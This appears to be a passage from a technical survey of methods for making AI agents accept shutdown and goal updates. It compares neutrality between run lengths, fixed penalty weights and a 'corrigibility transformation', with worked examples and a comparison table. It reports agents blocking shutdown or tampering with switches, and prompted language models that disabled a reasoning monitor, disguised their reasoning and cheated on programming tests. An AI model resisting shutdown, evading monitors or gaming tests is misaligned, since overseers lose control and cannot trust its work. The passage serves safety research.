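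Thorstad objects that neutrality reduces performance too much. If a longer run lets an agent collect far more coins, an ordinary agent presses the delay button every time, while a neutral one still picks the short run half the time. Adding coins to the long run can make this loss arbitrarily large. He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not having paid their taxes whether or not they go to jail, which ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

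The measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that an agent trained to collect the most coins overall would prefer longer runs and might resist shutdown. The loss is also at most half of the best possible return for an agent that splits its runs evenly between two lengths. If the theory holds, a neutral agent in deployment does its task as well as it can and treats the chance of shutdown as fixed, rather than choosing at random how long to run.

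Stopping an agent from delaying its shutdown always means giving up what the delay would have earned. Thorstad's objection is stronger where a longer run is harmless. A neutral agent has no reason to spend resources on maintenance if the only benefit is a longer run, even if its operators would want it to. The team plans to measure performance without adjusting for run length, which would show how much this matters in practice.

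### Fixed weights that outrank the task

Nayebi sets the penalties in advance and makes them large enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain from its task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms:

1. Deference is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts without it or switches itself off.
2. Switch access is minus the absolute change in the predicted probability that the off-switch works.
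3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution is minus the average absolute change in how well the agent could achieve a set of other goals.
5. Task reward lies between −B and B.

The weights α₁ to α₅ are positive, fall in that order and satisfy three further conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅ / |c|

The constant |c|, at most 1, is the size of a caution penalty that must outweigh any task reward. If B is 1 and |c| is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet every condition.

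The main theorem covers a single round in which the agent can disable the switch and act, wait for a human to approve or stop the action, or switch itself off. If the weights meet the conditions and the agent maximises the sum exactly, it always waits for the human, does not change how the switch is predicted to work, tells the truth and minimises its side effects. It then does its task as well as these priorities allow.

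In this game the agent can tamper with the switch only by disabling it. If the agent could also make the switch slightly less reliable, the weights in the example might not stop it. A drop of five percentage points incurs a penalty of 23 × 0.05 = 1.15, while the task reward can improve by as much as 2. To rule out every change above one percentage point, the weight on switch access would have to exceed 200. Training with a learned multiplier on absolute shifts can find the necessary weight, but a designer who knows B can calculate a safe weight without training.

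The switch term also measures only whether the switch works, not how likely people are to use it. The truthfulness term penalises lies, but an agent could discourage people from pressing the switch by telling them only reassuring truths. A constraint on the press probability would count the resulting drop as a shift.

Nayebi extends the result to terms that the agent learns imperfectly. The chance of failure in one round is at most a constant times the total error. The total error is the agent's shortfall from the best policy plus four times the largest error in the learned sum. With the weights above, the constant is about 11, so an error of 0.01 in the learned sum alone allows a chance of failure of up to 44%. Larger gaps between the weights lower the constant.

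The extension to many rounds applies only to agents that heavily discount future rewards. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and S is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. One of these margins is smaller than α₄, while S is more than four times α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent gives a reward one step ahead less than about 11% of the weight of an immediate reward, whereas safe reinforcement learning experiments commonly use a γ of 0.99. Nayebi also suggests ways to estimate each term for a language model, such as fact-checking its statements to measure truthfulness, but does not report an experiment.

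### Acting as if it could refuse

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes giving an agent the ability to refuse an update to its goal at no cost, and then rewarding it for not using that ability. Hudson counts a shutdown as one kind of update. The construction has three steps:

1. Split every action into two versions, one that refuses any update request and one that accepts it.
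2. Estimate how much the agent would earn under its original goal by taking each action and refusing.
3. Pay the agent that amount as soon as it chooses the action, whichever version it chose, plus a small bonus if it accepts updates. It gets no other reward, so it never has to plan ahead.

An agent that can refuse a request without penalty has no reason to spend effort preventing one, so the action that just does the task well has the highest estimate. The bonus then makes the agent accept any request it receives.

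In Leike and colleagues' corridor, for example, the direct route returns 40 if the agent is not interrupted and −100 if it is, with equal chances as before. Suppose a detour to disable the interruption adds five steps and the bonus is 1.

| Choice | Return under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 40 | 40 |
| Direct route, accept | −30 | 41 |
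| Detour, refuse | 35 | 35 |
| Detour, accept | 35 | 36 |

The transformed agent takes the direct route and accepts the interruption. Hudson proved that, for any goal that doesn't place value on which goal the agent has, the transformed agent has no incentive to prevent updates and performs as well as the original until the first request. The performance result also requires that the same action have the same effects in the world whichever goal the agent has. People may well treat a more obedient agent differently, but Hudson expects this to help the agent, because people should be more willing to cooperate with it.

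As with compensation, the agent ignores what it would lose from an intervention but still counts what it would gain by blocking one. If it could refuse requests without penalty, it would expect 11 from Prevent in variant B and 10 from Leave, so it would block the button to keep out dust and then accept any request that still got through. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and that the method gives it no reason to avoid blocking requests when it loses nothing by doing so.

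The second step also needs good estimates. A neural network can learn them only if some refusals take effect during training, which may be risky outside a simulator.

Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In the first, the agent passed two kinds of tile that could shut it down, and it was supposed to disable only the unauthorised kind. The transformed agents usually did this, while agents with ordinary rewards, extra rewards for updates, or a built-in rule to accept updates almost never did. In the second, picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update. A large reward for updates worked almost as well as the transformation, except that agents often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went to the supervised fruit to get updated.

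A third test used three language models and programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found a plan to cheat. When also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of runs. Describing the transformed goal in the prompt reduced this rate to 1% and reduced attempts to disguise their reasoning from 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated in about 92% of runs, as expected, because the transformation keeps the original goal of passing the tests. This test shows that the models can follow a description of the transformed goal, but it does not show that training would instil that goal.

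### Comparison with learned multipliers

Nayebi's switch term and a constraint on absolute shifts both penalise an agent that blocks the button for an unrelated benefit. The other methods only make the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed, but several of them set the right compensating reward or value for each situation, which a single multiplier can't do.

| Method | What the designer must know | Guarantee under ideal conditions | Tests so far |
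|---|---|---|---|
| Learned multiplier | The press probability under the agent and under the baseline | The average shift stays within the tolerance, but the agent may still have a stake in the button | Robot hazards and language-model safety, but not a shutdown button |
| Safe interruptibility | Which events to treat as overrides | The agent learns as if overrides never happened | Small gridworlds |
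| Balancing terms | What the agent would earn with and without a press | The agent gains nothing by moving the press | A simulated factory with a perfect planner |
| DReST | The possible run lengths and roughly the best reward for each | The agent chooses evenly between run lengths in training; further assumptions link this to accepting shutdown | Gridworlds and two small language models |
| Fixed weights | A bound on the task reward, and measures of switch access, truth and side effects | In one round, the agent waits for approval and leaves the switch working | None |
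| Corrigibility transformation | What each action would earn if the agent could refuse updates | The agent accepts updates and pays nothing to avoid them | Two gridworlds and three prompted language models |
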